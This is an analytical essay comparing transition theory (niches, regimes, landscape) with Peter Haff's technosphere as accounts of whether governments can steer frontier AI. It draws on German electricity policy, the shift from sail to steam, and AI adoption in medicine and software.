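# Frontier AI as a Socio-Technical Transition or as an Autonomous Technosphere

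## What the two models are asked to explain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies, chips, data centres and money that produce them. A government that wants frontier AI built more slowly, built for other purposes or kept out of certain kinds of work needs to know whether it can bring this about. If it can, it must decide whether to act on the laboratories, on the chips and electricity they need, or on the firms and agencies that use the finished models. Scholars debated similar questions long before large language models existed, mostly about power stations, cars and industrial technology in general. Two bodies of theory from those debates lead to very different answers.

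One model is the multi-level perspective, here called the transition model, which Arie Rip, René Kemp, Frank Geels and others developed from the 1990s onwards. It explains how one technology and the institutions around it give way to another. *The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (Wesche and Hendriks, 2026) describes change as the result of interplay between niches (protected spaces where new technologies develop), regimes (the rules and routines that keep an existing system stable) and the landscape (outside developments such as wars and recessions). Firms, voters, activists and ministries bring about the change. A government can therefore steer a large technology, though doing so is slow and expensive and depends heavily on timing.

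The other model is the technosphere of Peter Haff, a physicist by training and an emeritus professor of geology and engineering at Duke University. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) defines the technosphere as the interlinked network of the world's humans and technological artefacts, and says it is "largely beyond human control". Its parts include governments, cell phones and farm soil, so a government that tries to steer it is one component trying to direct the whole. His critics Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, describe Haff's technosphere as developing "largely independently of human intentions". This is slightly stronger than Haff's wording, because he adds that the system responds to what people do.

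### What there is to steer

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. It has to run in a data centre to do anything, and it earns money only once customers arrange some of their work around it. Frontier AI is therefore a socio-technical system, which *Sustainability Transitions Research* (2025) defines as a combination of intertwined technological artefacts and social structures. The social part includes investors, power companies, copyright law, and the habits of office workers who now draft emails with a chatbot.

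Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, links these pieces in a chain. Finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure sets the conditions for capability, and capability makes productivity possible without guaranteeing it. Expectations of productivity then attract the next round of finance. The paper is conceptual and tests no data, so the chain is best used as a list of places where a government might act, and it doesn't show whether acting there would help.

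The most useful way to divide the chain is between development, the training of more capable models, and deployment, where and how people use them. A health regulator can forbid AI diagnosis without affecting training, and a limit on chips for training leaves existing models in service. Not every government can influence both. Herrera points out, with Spain and Chile in mind, that economies away from the frontier may adopt AI widely while controlling little of the finance or infrastructure beneath it. Chile can write rules for AI in its clinics but has far less say over what next year's models will be able to do.

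### Agency, structure and determinism

The dispute rests on an old distinction in sociology between agency and structure. Agency is the capacity to act deliberately, rather than by force, accident or habit. Structure is the set of arrangements that shape what people do, such as laws, markets, routines and existing equipment. Donges and colleagues describe the two as a loop, in which structure shapes individual behaviour and individual behaviour adds up to structure. An engineer who resigns because she thinks her company is moving recklessly is exercising agency. If the company fills her post within the month because investors expect the next model on schedule, its response is an effect of structure. Both models include agency and structure, but they differ on how much agency is left when the system is very large.

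Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change more than the reverse. It makes two claims, that technology develops along a path people can barely alter and that its arrival then determines what society will look like. The strong form accepts both outright. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, quotes its best-known line, Karl Marx's "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord". In the weak form, technology makes some choices easier and others harder, but people still choose. The pressure on them often comes from competition. A firm or an army can refuse a useful technology, but if its rivals adopt it, refusal becomes harder to sustain every year, and in the end few refuse. Adoption can therefore look almost inevitable even though no law of nature requires it.

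According to Smith's summary, historians who study where technologies come from generally conclude that technologies are social products and open to democratic control. This counts against the strong form, but much less against the weak one, since a social product can be very hard to change once it is in place.

Public talk about AI, unlike the historians' accounts, tends to treat the technology as an outside force. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), takes the US senator Bernie Sanders as his example. In an October 2025 video on jobs, Sanders treated AI as something acting on Americans from outside, with nobody in particular in charge of it. Zachary calls this view wholly deterministic, which seems too strong, because Sanders also said that the outcome was not inevitable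 and proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care. These remedies would adjust society to the technology without changing the technology itself. Zachary sees the same pattern among politicians generally, who offer "guardrails" for AI while nobody proposes to design a different motor.

Haff's account does not fit neatly under either form of determinism. His technosphere includes people, corporations and governments, so technology is not acting on society from outside. He claims that no one controls the system, but he does not specify where it is heading. He holds that its future is unpredictable wherever it depends on knowledge that people do not yet have.

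### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" causes the most confusion here because people who work on AI already use it in a different sense. They call an AI agent autonomous when it carries out a task, such as by searching, writing code and sending messages, without step-by-step instructions or a person approving each action. Haff means that nobody controls the whole technological system, which is the older usage in political thought. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) applies the term to any view on which technology is "somehow out of control by human agency", and traces such worries back to the early nineteenth century.

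*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of the traces that future technology might leave for distant astronomers to detect, treats the lack of a central planner and the autonomy of technology as separate ideas. It describes today's technosphere as having no central planning at the planetary level. It also grades possible futures by how far technology stands between people and the world, and in the top grade, fully autonomous technological agents deal with their surroundings "without a human in the loop".

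Either kind of autonomy can occur without the other. The world's road traffic grew for most of a century with no one in overall charge, though a human drove every vehicle. Conversely, a company might run an agent that needs no instructions and still be able to switch it off at any time. Haff claims autonomy only for the whole system. He writes that the technosphere has a purpose, its own survival, but adds that this implies no consciousness or intention. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is therefore not by itself evidence for the technosphere model, and an obedient one is not evidence against it.

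The system-level idea faces a political objection. Winner quotes a good version of it from Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." On this view, talk of runaway technology hides the people who make the decisions and makes it harder to do anything about them. Winner concedes that such criticism makes a great deal of sense. It also has some force for frontier AI, where a few companies with identifiable chief executives train the leading models. Haff could reply that a chief executive who slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. Whether that reply works depends on what happens when people try to slow down.

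### What would tell the models apart

Explaining past events is the easiest task for either model and the least useful for comparing them. If a government tried to halt new data centres and gave up after two years, a transition scholar would point to sunk investments, lobbying and regulations that favour established firms. Haff would say that the parts of a system tend to keep it supplied with energy and materials, and that a ministry is one such part. Both explanations fit, so a single failed policy is not enough to decide between the models.

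The two models are easier to tell apart by their predictions, though neither camp has made many about AI, so some have to be inferred. If the transition model is right, the same policy could fail in one decade and succeed in the next, because an outside shock had weakened the old arrangements or a workable alternative had become cheap. If Haff is right, timing should matter less than whether a policy restricts the system's energy and resources. Policies that do should fade or fail nearly everywhere, while attempts to redirect growth might survive. A lasting international limit on the computing power used for frontier AI would count against Haff's model. It would count against the transition model if well-timed restrictions with broad support and a good alternative kept failing in one country after another.

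Neither model has much of a forecasting record. In an essay from about 25 years ago, which Zachary quotes, Langdon Winner complained that scholars' theories of the social shaping of technology were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for current matters. The complaint applies to some extent to the transition model, whose support comes largely from historical case studies. Haff gives up on detailed prediction in principle.

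The models also differ on what a policymaker should do. Someone persuaded by the transition model would subsidise research and early buyers, regulate, build infrastructure, and sometimes phase out the old technology. Haff advises people to give up the idea of control and seek a compromise in which they support more energy use overall and in return try to channel it into fields such as medicine or the capture of carbon from the air. That is still an attempt to alter where a technology goes, so the models differ less in practice than the word "autonomous" suggests.

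### Three tests of a steering attempt

Steering here means deliberately changing the speed, direction or uses of a technology, and it can fall well short of full control. Observers can check whether the change lasted, whether the activity merely moved elsewhere, and whether the technology changed direction or only pace. German electricity policy, the worked example in Wesche and Hendriks, shows why each check is needed.

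It is hard to judge early whether a policy will last. Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, decided to phase out nuclear power. After years of lobbying by the utilities, the conservative-liberal government elected in 2009 overturned the decision. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the same government reversed itself and set 2022 as the target date for the phase-out. An observer would have called the policy a failure in 2010 and a success in 2012. Any verdict on an AI policy that is only a year or two old deserves the same caution.

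Relocation is harder to judge because it depends on the activity. German support for solar power built up a domestic industry whose sales grew from €201 million in 2000 to €7 billion in 2008. Many of the manufacturers later went bankrupt as cheaper Chinese panels arrived, and much of the manufacturing moved abroad, though the installed panels stayed in Germany. AI development looks more likely to relocate than deployment. If one country forbids a large training run, the company may be able to do it in another. A ban on AI marking of school exams would not push the activity abroad, because the pupils stay where they are.

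Renewables supplied 3.6% of German electricity in 1990 and 44.6% in 2022. This was a change of direction, because it changed what the system runs on. Later governments cut the guaranteed payments to slow this growth, but renewables kept spreading, so the cuts affected pace at most. A six-month pause in AI training, after which the same companies resume the same work, would also change only the pace, though it might still be worthwhile if someone used the time well. A rule that led companies to build a different kind of system would change the direction.

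Passing all three tests does not prove that the policy was responsible. The worldwide average cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by 85% between 2010 and 2020, and German law was only one influence. But the tests do guard against counting announcements as results. At least 12 companies had published frontier AI safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). These frameworks describe tests and precautions that developers intend to apply as their models become more capable, so counting them does not show whether any company trained a model differently as a result.

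### Two theories far from home

Neither model was originally about AI. Transition scholars worked on energy, transport, housing and food, and *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review across several disciplines, still presents the transition model as a model of energy transitions, with oil prices and the geopolitics of fossil fuels as the landscape. Those cases have an old system to replace and usually a public goal, such as lower emissions, to measure progress against. Frontier AI has no obvious predecessor and no agreed goal, and it affects many sectors at once. The German case covers 36 years and is unfinished, whereas AI companies release new models within months of the last ones. Anyone applying the transition model to AI has to say what the regime is, and whether the AI companies are challengers to it or already its core.

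Haff's account is hard to apply to frontier AI because it concerns a much larger system. He was trying to describe the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity marks the whole planet, and his entry lists computers and computer networks among many other contents of the technosphere without discussing AI. What is true of the whole technosphere need not be true of one part. For example, nobody controls the traffic of a large city, but the tram company can close a line. To extend Haff's conclusion to frontier AI, one would have to show either that frontier AI is itself large and tangled enough to escape control, or that the wider system depends on it so heavily that nobody could now restrain it separately.

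## The transition model: niches, regimes and landscape

The transition model grew out of the Twente school, a group of scholars named after a Dutch university and centred on Arie Rip and Johan Schot. The group drew on evolutionary economics, in which firms produce variations and markets select among them, and on the sociology of technology, in which engineers, users and officials must agree on what a new device is for before it settles into a stable form. Rip and René Kemp set out a basic three-level version in a 1996 report for the American research organisation Battelle, whose press published an edited version as the chapter *Technological change* (1998). They followed a single innovation as it starts in a niche, enters an existing regime and eventually becomes part of the landscape, as roads and mains electricity have.

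Frank Geels, then a doctoral student at Twente, wanted to explain how one whole way of meeting a need replaces another. His 2001 conference paper, *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes*, set out the fuller model and illustrated it with the change from sailing ships to steamships. The journal version followed in 2002. Geels also wrote the chapter on the model in Wesche and Hendriks's *Introduction to Sustainability Transitions Research* (2026), the open-access Cambridge book that contains the German electricity case, so the judgement that the case fits the model comes from the model's main architect.

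### The three levels

Geels distinguishes two kinds of niche. Technological niches depend on subsidies and special arrangements, while in market niches customers buy the innovation because it meets an unusual need. Trials of electric cars in La Rochelle and Gothenburg were technological niches. Early steamboats found a market niche as harbour tugs, manoeuvring sailing ships decades before steam took over ocean freight. People in a niche share broad hopes but few firm rules, and their networks are fragile. French work on fuel cells for electric vehicles, for example, lost its backers in the 1970s.

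The regime is harder to define, and its definition has broadened. Rip and Kemp, whom Geels quotes, called it "the rule-set or grammar embedded in a complex of engineering practices", along with the related products, skills and ways of defining problems. Engineers who share these rules look for improvements in the same places, so a technology can advance along a predictable path without anyone planning it. Geels added the rules that guide users, regulators, suppliers and banks. *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) sorts the rules into regulative ones such as laws and standards, normative ones such as values and expected roles, and cognitive ones such as beliefs about which problems are worth solving.

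Geels's early list of what made up a regime included infrastructure and technology as well as policy and cultural meaning, so the word covered both rules and things. Researchers who tried to apply it complained that it was unclear, and transition scholars later split the concept. The socio-technical system now means the tangible parts, such as power stations and cables, and the regime means the rules and institutions that guide the people who build, run and use them. The split matters for steering because the two can change at very different speeds. A parliament can rewrite the rules for selling electricity much faster than a country can replace coal plants that last for decades.

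A development belongs to the landscape if the members of niches and regimes cannot influence it in the short run. Geels and Schot include conditions that barely change (such as climate), long trends (such as Germany's industrialisation in the late nineteenth century) and sudden shocks (such as a war or a jump in the oil price). These developments affect niches and regimes only if people notice, interpret and act on them, so the same shock can overturn a policy in one country and leave it unchanged in a neighbouring one.

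Geels offered all three levels as analytical concepts, not as descriptions of reality. Niches and regimes are both communities whose members share rules, but they differ in size and stability. A utility can run coal plants within the regime and try out solar panels in a niche at the same time.

### Lock-in and the four phases

Established regimes resist change through three kinds of lock-in mechanism, all of which occur in electricity systems. Techno-economic mechanisms include sunk investment and low costs. A utility that has paid for a coal plant wants to run it, and the plant is cheap to run because it is large and engineers have spent decades improving the type. Social and cognitive mechanisms include managers' tendency to overlook anything smaller than a power station, trust between firms and officials who have dealt with each other for years, and household habits. Political mechanisms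 consist of regulations that favour existing firms and the lobbying that keeps those regulations in force. Economists have a formal theory of part of this, based on increasing returns, but the transition model depends only on the looser point that a technology can stay in place after a better one exists.

Because of this resistance, Geels expects a successful innovation to go through four phases, which British shipping illustrates. In the experimentation phase, outsiders work on something that performs badly and has no settled form. British inventors tried steam tugs from the late 1780s, and contemporaries thought them technically sound but commercially hopeless. Robert Fulton found the first real market in 1807, carrying passengers on the Hudson River in America. In the stabilisation phase, the innovation gains a dependable source of money and designers converge on a standard form. From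 1838 the British government subsidised steamships to carry mail within the Empire. Over the following decades, screw propellers replaced paddle wheels and builders moved from wood to iron.

In the diffusion phase, the new technology competes directly with the established one, and outside events can strongly affect the outcome. The Irish famine and the revolutions of 1848 sent large numbers of emigrants across the Atlantic. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the route to India and China for steamers, but sailing ships could not use it. Builders of sailing ships responded with bigger hulls and more sail. Steam's share of registered British tonnage was 4.7% in 1850, 16.6% in 1869 and 51% in 1883. In the institutionalisation phase, the new arrangement becomes normal. By 1900 shipowners had a worldwide network of coaling stations, enlarged ports, and joint-stock companies to finance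 their fleets.

Steamships made up half of British tonnage 76 years after Fulton's boat. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Low-carbon transitions* gives 40 to 50 years as the usual length of a transition.

### Four pathways

Steamships drove sailing ships off the main routes, and the established builders never managed the switch to iron and steam. Geels and Schot argued that not every transition replaces incumbent firms with outsiders in this way. In their account, the course of a transition depends on whether innovations are ready when outside pressure arrives, and on whether they compete with the existing system or can be added to it. Without outside pressure, they expect the regime to go on reproducing itself even if radical alternatives exist.

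| Pathway | Outside pressure | State of the innovations | Established firms and authorities | Example in Geels and Schot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate | Not yet ready | Survive by changing direction | Dutch cities, from cesspools to sewers |
| Substitution | Strong | Ready, and in competition with the old technology | Often fail | British shipping, from sail to steam |
| Reconfiguration | Present, but not the main driver | Components that fit the existing system | Mostly survive, while suppliers compete | American factories, to mass production |
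| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large, sudden and from several directions | Several, none ready | Lose faith and stop defending the regime | American transport, from carriages to cars |

In the Dutch case, the transition came mostly from a change in ideas. In the 1850s doctors found statistical links between infectious disease and filth, but city governments did little because they wanted to keep taxes low for the roughly 15% of the population who could vote. Growing slums, Pasteur's work on micro-organisms and a wider electorate gradually changed their minds. The Hague built sewers in 1893 and Amsterdam followed in 1914. City governments stayed in charge throughout but came to see public hygiene as their job.

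American factories changed piece by piece. Electric motors supplied 5% of their power in 1899 and 25% in 1909. A machine with its own motor no longer had to stand next to a shaft turned by a steam engine, so engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Ford combined this way of arranging machines with assembly lines and interchangeable parts at his Highland Park factory in 1913. The clothing and printing firms that bought motors in the 1890s were solving their own problems and had no plan for mass production.

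The American car only partly fits de-alignment, the pathway Geels and Schot use it to illustrate. In this pathway, the old regime falls apart and several alternatives compete for a long time before one becomes dominant. Car sales fit this quite well. In 1900 Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and only 936 gasoline cars, and by 1905 gasoline had pulled far ahead with 18,699. But the electric tram had become dominant well before the car displaced it. Electric lines made up 16% of American street railways in 1890 and 97% in 1902. Geels and Schot admit that this departs from the pathway and call the case a mixture.

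They also expect some transitions to move between pathways. If pressure builds slowly, they expect established firms to adjust first, then adopt new components, and give way to newcomers only if neither is enough. By the time the chapter in Wesche and Hendriks appeared, transition scholars increasingly saw simple substitution as the exception, at least where a whole system changes. They had also found many established firms investing in the new technology instead of just resisting it.

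### German electricity, 1986 to 2022

In the 1980s, German wind turbines and solar panels were niche technologies. Research programmes dating from the oil crises of the 1970s supported them, but poor performance and high costs kept them from spreading. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned public opinion against nuclear power, and some farmers, citizens and anti-nuclear activists put up wind turbines to show that there was an alternative. The conservative-liberal governments of the time still supported nuclear power.

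The Feed-In Law of 1990, which changed this, passed almost by accident. Parliament had defeated several earlier proposals to support a market for renewables, but that year the government was preoccupied with reunification. The law obliged utilities to buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price. Few people expected it to do much. In 1994 Angela Merkel, the environment minister, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4% of Germany's electricity.

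Payments of 90% of the retail price, however, made onshore wind worth building. A turbine industry developed, and its success won support from the outlying regions of northern Germany. The law had passed without much attention, but it had organised defenders by 1997, when the utilities persuaded the government to propose lower payments. Environmental groups protested alongside metalworkers, farmers and churches, and parliament rejected the proposal.

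The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 went further with its Renewable Energy Act, which guaranteed a fixed payment for 20 years at a rate that depended on how mature each technology was. The renewable share rose from 6.6% in 2000 to 15.9% in 2009. Households, farmers, municipal utilities and project developers did most of the building, and the big utilities still produced only 6.5% of renewable electricity in 2010. Four of them had come to control 90% of the wholesale market and were investing in new coal and gas plants and expansion abroad. Their lobbying reversed the nuclear phase-out, but the reversal lasted only until the Fukushima accident.

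The growth of renewables then hurt the utilities through the market. Wind and solar power cost almost nothing to produce once the equipment is in place, so they sell first, which lowers the wholesale price and takes market share from fossil plants. The financial crisis had already reduced demand, and the nuclear phase-out forced the utilities to write off reactors. In 2014 E.ON split in two, separating its conventional power stations from its renewables, grids and customer services. RWE announced a similar separation in 2015, and Vattenfall offered its German brown-coal business for sale.

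Germany eventually got the increase in renewable electricity and the reduction in nuclear power that the Social Democrats and Greens wanted, but nobody foresaw the solar boom after 2006. Panel prices fell faster than the guaranteed payments, so a solar roof became a good investment for a household or a farm. Customers paid for the boom through a surcharge that rose from 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to 6.24 cents in 2014, by which time German retail electricity prices were the highest in Europe. On sunny, windy days, supply could exceed demand and push the market price below zero.

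The government responded by cutting the payments, and from 2017 it replaced them with auctions, which suited large companies. It also promoted offshore wind, where projects are big enough to interest the utilities. These changes brought the utilities back in after farmers and households had led the early growth. The transition looks like substitution up to about 2011 and more like reconfiguration afterwards.

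Germany's responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima offer a rough test of the claim about timing. In 1986 the alternatives to nuclear power barely worked, and the government kept its nuclear policy. By 2011 renewables were a substantial industry with political allies, and the government reversed its policy after a similar shock. Geels and Schot would expect this, but it is only one pair of events, and politics had changed as well. Germany had already decided once to phase out nuclear power, so in 2011 the government could return to a known policy.

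### What governments can do

The most direct advice to governments is to protect innovations before they are commercially viable. According to Schot and Geels, researchers in strategic niche management, a branch of the field, assume that shaping protected spaces can help an innovation develop by letting people adapt the technology, its uses and the regulations to one another. Early writers on the approach sometimes claimed that nurturing niches could bring about a transition. German experience before 1990 suggests that such nurturing is seldom enough, since research funding sustained wind and solar power but did not make them widespread.

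Changing the rules of selection did far more. The Feed-In Law changed what utilities had to buy and what they had to pay, rather than improving the turbines themselves. In 1990, California's Air Resources Board similarly gave battery vehicles a major boost by setting strict emission rules for cars. Some innovations spread because they fit the existing rules, but others spread only after their supporters have changed them. A government that relies on the market to choose will therefore mostly get innovations that fit the existing rules.

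Governments can also phase out the old technology directly. They have ordered or considered this for incandescent light bulbs, diesel and petrol cars, gas boilers and nuclear power, partly because waiting for an alternative to replace the old technology can take too long. But a phase-out gives well-funded companies a strong reason to fight it, as the German utilities did, and they won after just one favourable election.

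Governments cannot control when outside shocks happen, but they can prepare by having a workable alternative and a draft policy ready. Otherwise, the window of opportunity may close before an immature technology is ready.

Geels and Schot deny that anyone plans and coordinates a transition from the outset. Groups with different aims come into line along the way, if they do at all. Transitions also involve a trade-off between speed and depth. Electric cars, solar panels and wind turbines have spread quickly partly because they leave much of the surrounding system unchanged. Car sharing and whole-house retrofits require more of people, and they have remained small in scale.

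### The criticisms and the replies

*The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions* (Geels, 2011) replies to seven criticisms that had built up over a decade. They concern agency, the definition of regimes, a bias towards bottom-up change, the style of explanation, the methods, the landscape as a residual category, and the idea of levels. The replies vary a lot in strength, and Geels had already worked out several of them with Schot in 2007.

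The most successful reply is to the criticism that every story of a transition began in a niche and worked upwards. In two of the four pathways, established organisations largely carry out the change themselves, and the introduction of sewers in the Netherlands is a convincing example.

Critics complained that the model treated a transition as a process that runs by itself, with too little room for choice and conflict. Geels and Schot answered that the three-level diagram shows the long run, while detailed case studies show people lobbying, bargaining and changing their minds. The German case does show this, but the people appear more in its narrative than in the theory. The utilities lost their fight over feed-in payments in 1997 and won the one over nuclear power after 2009, and an observer could not have predicted either outcome from the three levels.

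The boundary of a regime is hard to draw. A switch from coal to gas is a change of regime if the regime is coal power, but only a minor change of fuel if the regime is the whole electricity system. Geels and Schot say that the analyst must choose the object of study before applying the levels. This is sensible advice, but two careful scholars who choose different objects can disagree about whether a transition happened at all.

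Critics also suspect that "landscape" just means whatever the other two levels leave out. Geels and Schot responded by classifying outside changes by frequency, size, speed and scope, which separates a brief shock in one area from an avalanche that hits many areas at once. This makes descriptions more precise but does not settle which causes belong in the landscape. The German case study counts the 1998 election as a landscape shock, although energy policy was among the issues the parties and their supporters had been fighting over. If analysts can move any awkward cause into the landscape, they will always have an explanation.

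Some sociologists reject levels altogether and see only people and things acting on one another. Geels can reply that his levels are analytical tools and that niches and regimes differ in degree, but this concedes much of their point. Stirling (2018) makes a related political criticism in *How Deep Is Incumbency?*. He argues that scholars who treat "the regime" as a single solid object make entrenched power look more compact than it is, and therefore easier for ordinary policy to shift. He puts more faith in grassroots mobilisation, cultural change and democratic struggle. His argument is conceptual, and the German protests of 1997 only partly support it, because the protesters were defending an ordinary policy instrument. If he is right, the transition model is too optimistic about governments' ability to steer a transition, but still right that organised people can steer one.

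### Prediction or narrative

The objections to explanation and method concern what the model is for. Sorrell (2017) criticises its reliance on single historical cases, with little comparison and too little attention to whether a particular mechanism was necessary, but he thinks the model is flexible enough to accommodate better methods. Geels and Schot defend what they call narrative explanation, which accounts for an outcome by the order and timing of events instead of by measuring how one variable depends on another. Historians explain wars this way, and the approach is respectable, but it makes it easy to fit the model to a case after the event.

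The four pathways come closest to prediction, because each states a condition and a result. Geels and Schot also list signs that an innovation is ready: a dominant design, powerful supporters, price and performance that are improving and expected to improve further, and a market share above 5%. Someone who applied the list to German renewables in 2009 would have correctly expected further growth, but extrapolating the existing trend would have given the same forecast.

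There is no comparable list for outside pressure. Geels and Schot distinguish moderate from strong pressure but give no scale, and in practice the strength of a shock tends to become clear from its effects. The COVID-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine disrupted German life far more than the Fukushima accident did. Yet Fukushima changed national policy on nuclear power, while neither the pandemic nor the war derailed the growth of renewables, although the war and the energy crisis led to more coal burning for a time.

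The choice of cases adds to the problem. All four of Geels and Schot's main examples ended in a new regime, though they say that nothing guarantees this. Testing whether the conditions matter would require cases in which the pressure was strong and the alternative was ready, but the regime did not change. Geels's chapter concludes that the German case "resonates very well" with the model, but most histories would fit a framework with movable boundaries and a flexible landscape.

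As it stands, the model mainly organises narratives. The closest it comes to a prediction is that the same pressure will have different effects depending on whether an alternative is ready. That claim is testable, and the two nuclear accidents are at least consistent with it. A minister could use the model to decide what to prepare before the next shock, but not to estimate the odds of success.

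## Frontier AI seen as a socio-technical transition

Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI models, were a niche technology for most of their history. Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, demonstrated an early one in 1958, but for long periods afterwards most AI researchers preferred other methods. Work on neural networks continued thanks to a few specialised uses and some patient funding. In the 1990s banks used networks from Bell Labs, then the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, to read handwritten amounts on cheques. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton, when few other funders were interested. In Geels's terms, cheque reading was a market niche and the Canadian programme was a technological niche.

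The isolation ended in 2012, when a network built by Hinton and two of his students won an annual contest for labelling photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and the team had trained it on two graphics chips meant for video games. Google bought their company in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that most leading language models still use. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on that design, in November 2022.

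This sequence fits three of Geels's four phases well: experimentation by outsiders, stabilisation around a standard design, and diffusion. It also supports the transition model's claim that choices and timing shape a technology as much as its own merits do. Video-game players paid for developing the chips, and a public research body sustained the field until the chips were good enough. Somebody would probably have made the method work sooner or later, as a determinist could argue, but a delay of 20 years would have put the technology in the hands of different companies under different laws.

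The AI companies now have a regime of their own, though most of its rules are unwritten. Engineers expect models to improve with more computing power and data, so they try those first. Investors value the companies on what future models may do. The companies compare their models on public tests and follow a rival's release with their own within months.

Rivalry between the United States and China belongs to the landscape, since no laboratory or regulator can end it in the short run. It affects AI mainly through the arguments people draw from it. *ai is not normal technology*, a LessWrong essay criticizing the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. A minister who accepts this will be reluctant to support a pause, whatever she thinks of the technology. The rivalry fits the landscape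 category imperfectly, because AI companies are not only under pressure from it but also feed it with their own warnings about China.

### A regime larger than any sector

Herrera treats AI as a "macro socio-technical regime" because much of what worries governments about AI happens outside the AI industry. Transition studies have usually dealt with one sector at a time, such as electricity or shipping. Herrera argues that AI needs a larger unit of analysis because it affects finance, labour, science, education, defence and public administration at once, and because all these uses depend on the same chips, data centres and energy.

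He describes a chain that runs from finance through infrastructure and capability to productivity. The chain becomes more useful when he asks what happens if its stages advance at different speeds, a condition he calls structural misalignment. If the gains investors expect stay well above the real ones for years, the debts from building data centres remain, and companies may automate work just to justify money they have already spent.

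In Herrera's account, whether a model raises output depends on the skills of the organisation that buys it, whether managers redesign jobs around it, how few suppliers control it, and how quickly institutions adapt. Two hospitals could buy the same model and get very different results.

Herrera concludes that governments should act on every link instead of waiting to regulate finished products. They can use measures such as financial supervision, competition law, procurement, technical standards and rules on access to computing power. He suggests giving most attention to computing sites and software platforms that become "regime-level" infrastructure by combining large investments, organisational dependence and public consequences. His main example is the European Union's AI gigafactories, large computing sites for training and running very big models.

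Herrera leaves these concepts for others to test, which would be hard because some misalignment exists in any growing industry and he sets no level at which it becomes dangerous. His concept of a regime also mixes buildings and chips with rules, an ambiguity that transition scholars had removed from Geels's early version. But the framework gives a reason to doubt determinism, because every link in it depends on a decision by an investor, a manager or an official.

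### Medicine: new parts in an old system

Other scholars start from one part of society. A 2025 article in *Big Data & Society* on the state and artificial neural networks uses transition theory to study how AI enters public administration. Medicine also suits this approach because its regime is unusually explicit. States license doctors, courts hold them liable for malpractice, professional codes set out their duties, and regulators approve drugs and devices.

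Medicine has all three kinds of lock-in. Hospitals have already paid for scanners and record systems. Insurers often pay by the procedure, so a tool that saves a doctor's time may not save the insurer money. Doctors learn by working under other doctors for years, and many patients want a person to be responsible for their care. Medical associations defend the licensing rules and have enough public standing to do so effectively.

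So far, people have adopted AI mostly where it fits these arrangements. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are better evidence of where adoption began than of its current extent.

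Radiology is a harder test because AI became good at reading images early. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models and yet employs more radiologists than before, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025). Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and faster reading can lead hospitals to order more scans. One well-known and wealthy clinic can't represent all hospitals, but its experience is evidence against the idea that capable machines quickly eliminate the professions whose tasks they perform.

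The likely pathway is therefore reconfiguration, in which hospitals and doctors stay in charge, suppliers compete to sell them components, and the components slowly change how the whole system works. A clinic that buys transcription software so its doctors can finish work earlier is not planning to reorganise medicine, just as American printing firms were not planning to bring about mass production when they bought electric motors.

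Faster change would require new rules of selection, like those the Feed-In Law provided for German wind power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of clinical trials. AI may speed up drug discovery, but trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and his co-authors ask, as many commentators do not, whether regulators could make testing itself faster, for example by accepting more of it in computer simulation. Regulators can also create protected niches, as Utah has done with a pilot that lets an AI issue acne prescriptions under close supervision.

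Patients could make this transition less orderly. Malpractice law and professional codes bind doctors, but they have little effect on someone who shows a chatbot a photograph of a rash instead of making an appointment. If many people did this for serious complaints, medicine would move towards substitution, and the established institutions might lose influence before they had agreed on any reform.

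Software has far fewer gatekeepers than medicine. A programmer needs no licence to try a new tool, and can often tell within minutes whether the code works. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) observed that the problem of adapting had reached software engineering and AI research first. The transition model would predict this contrast with medicine, since the same AI systems are subject to different rules in the two fields. But the rules explain only some of the difference, because AI is also particularly good at coding, partly because developers can train it on tasks with checkable answers.

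### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor had made the general argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies, but over decades. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption, which is slower. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and in the last stage people adapt to software tailored to each of them.

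Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention alone does not bring the last stage much closer. Their example of how long that stage can take is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are plain.

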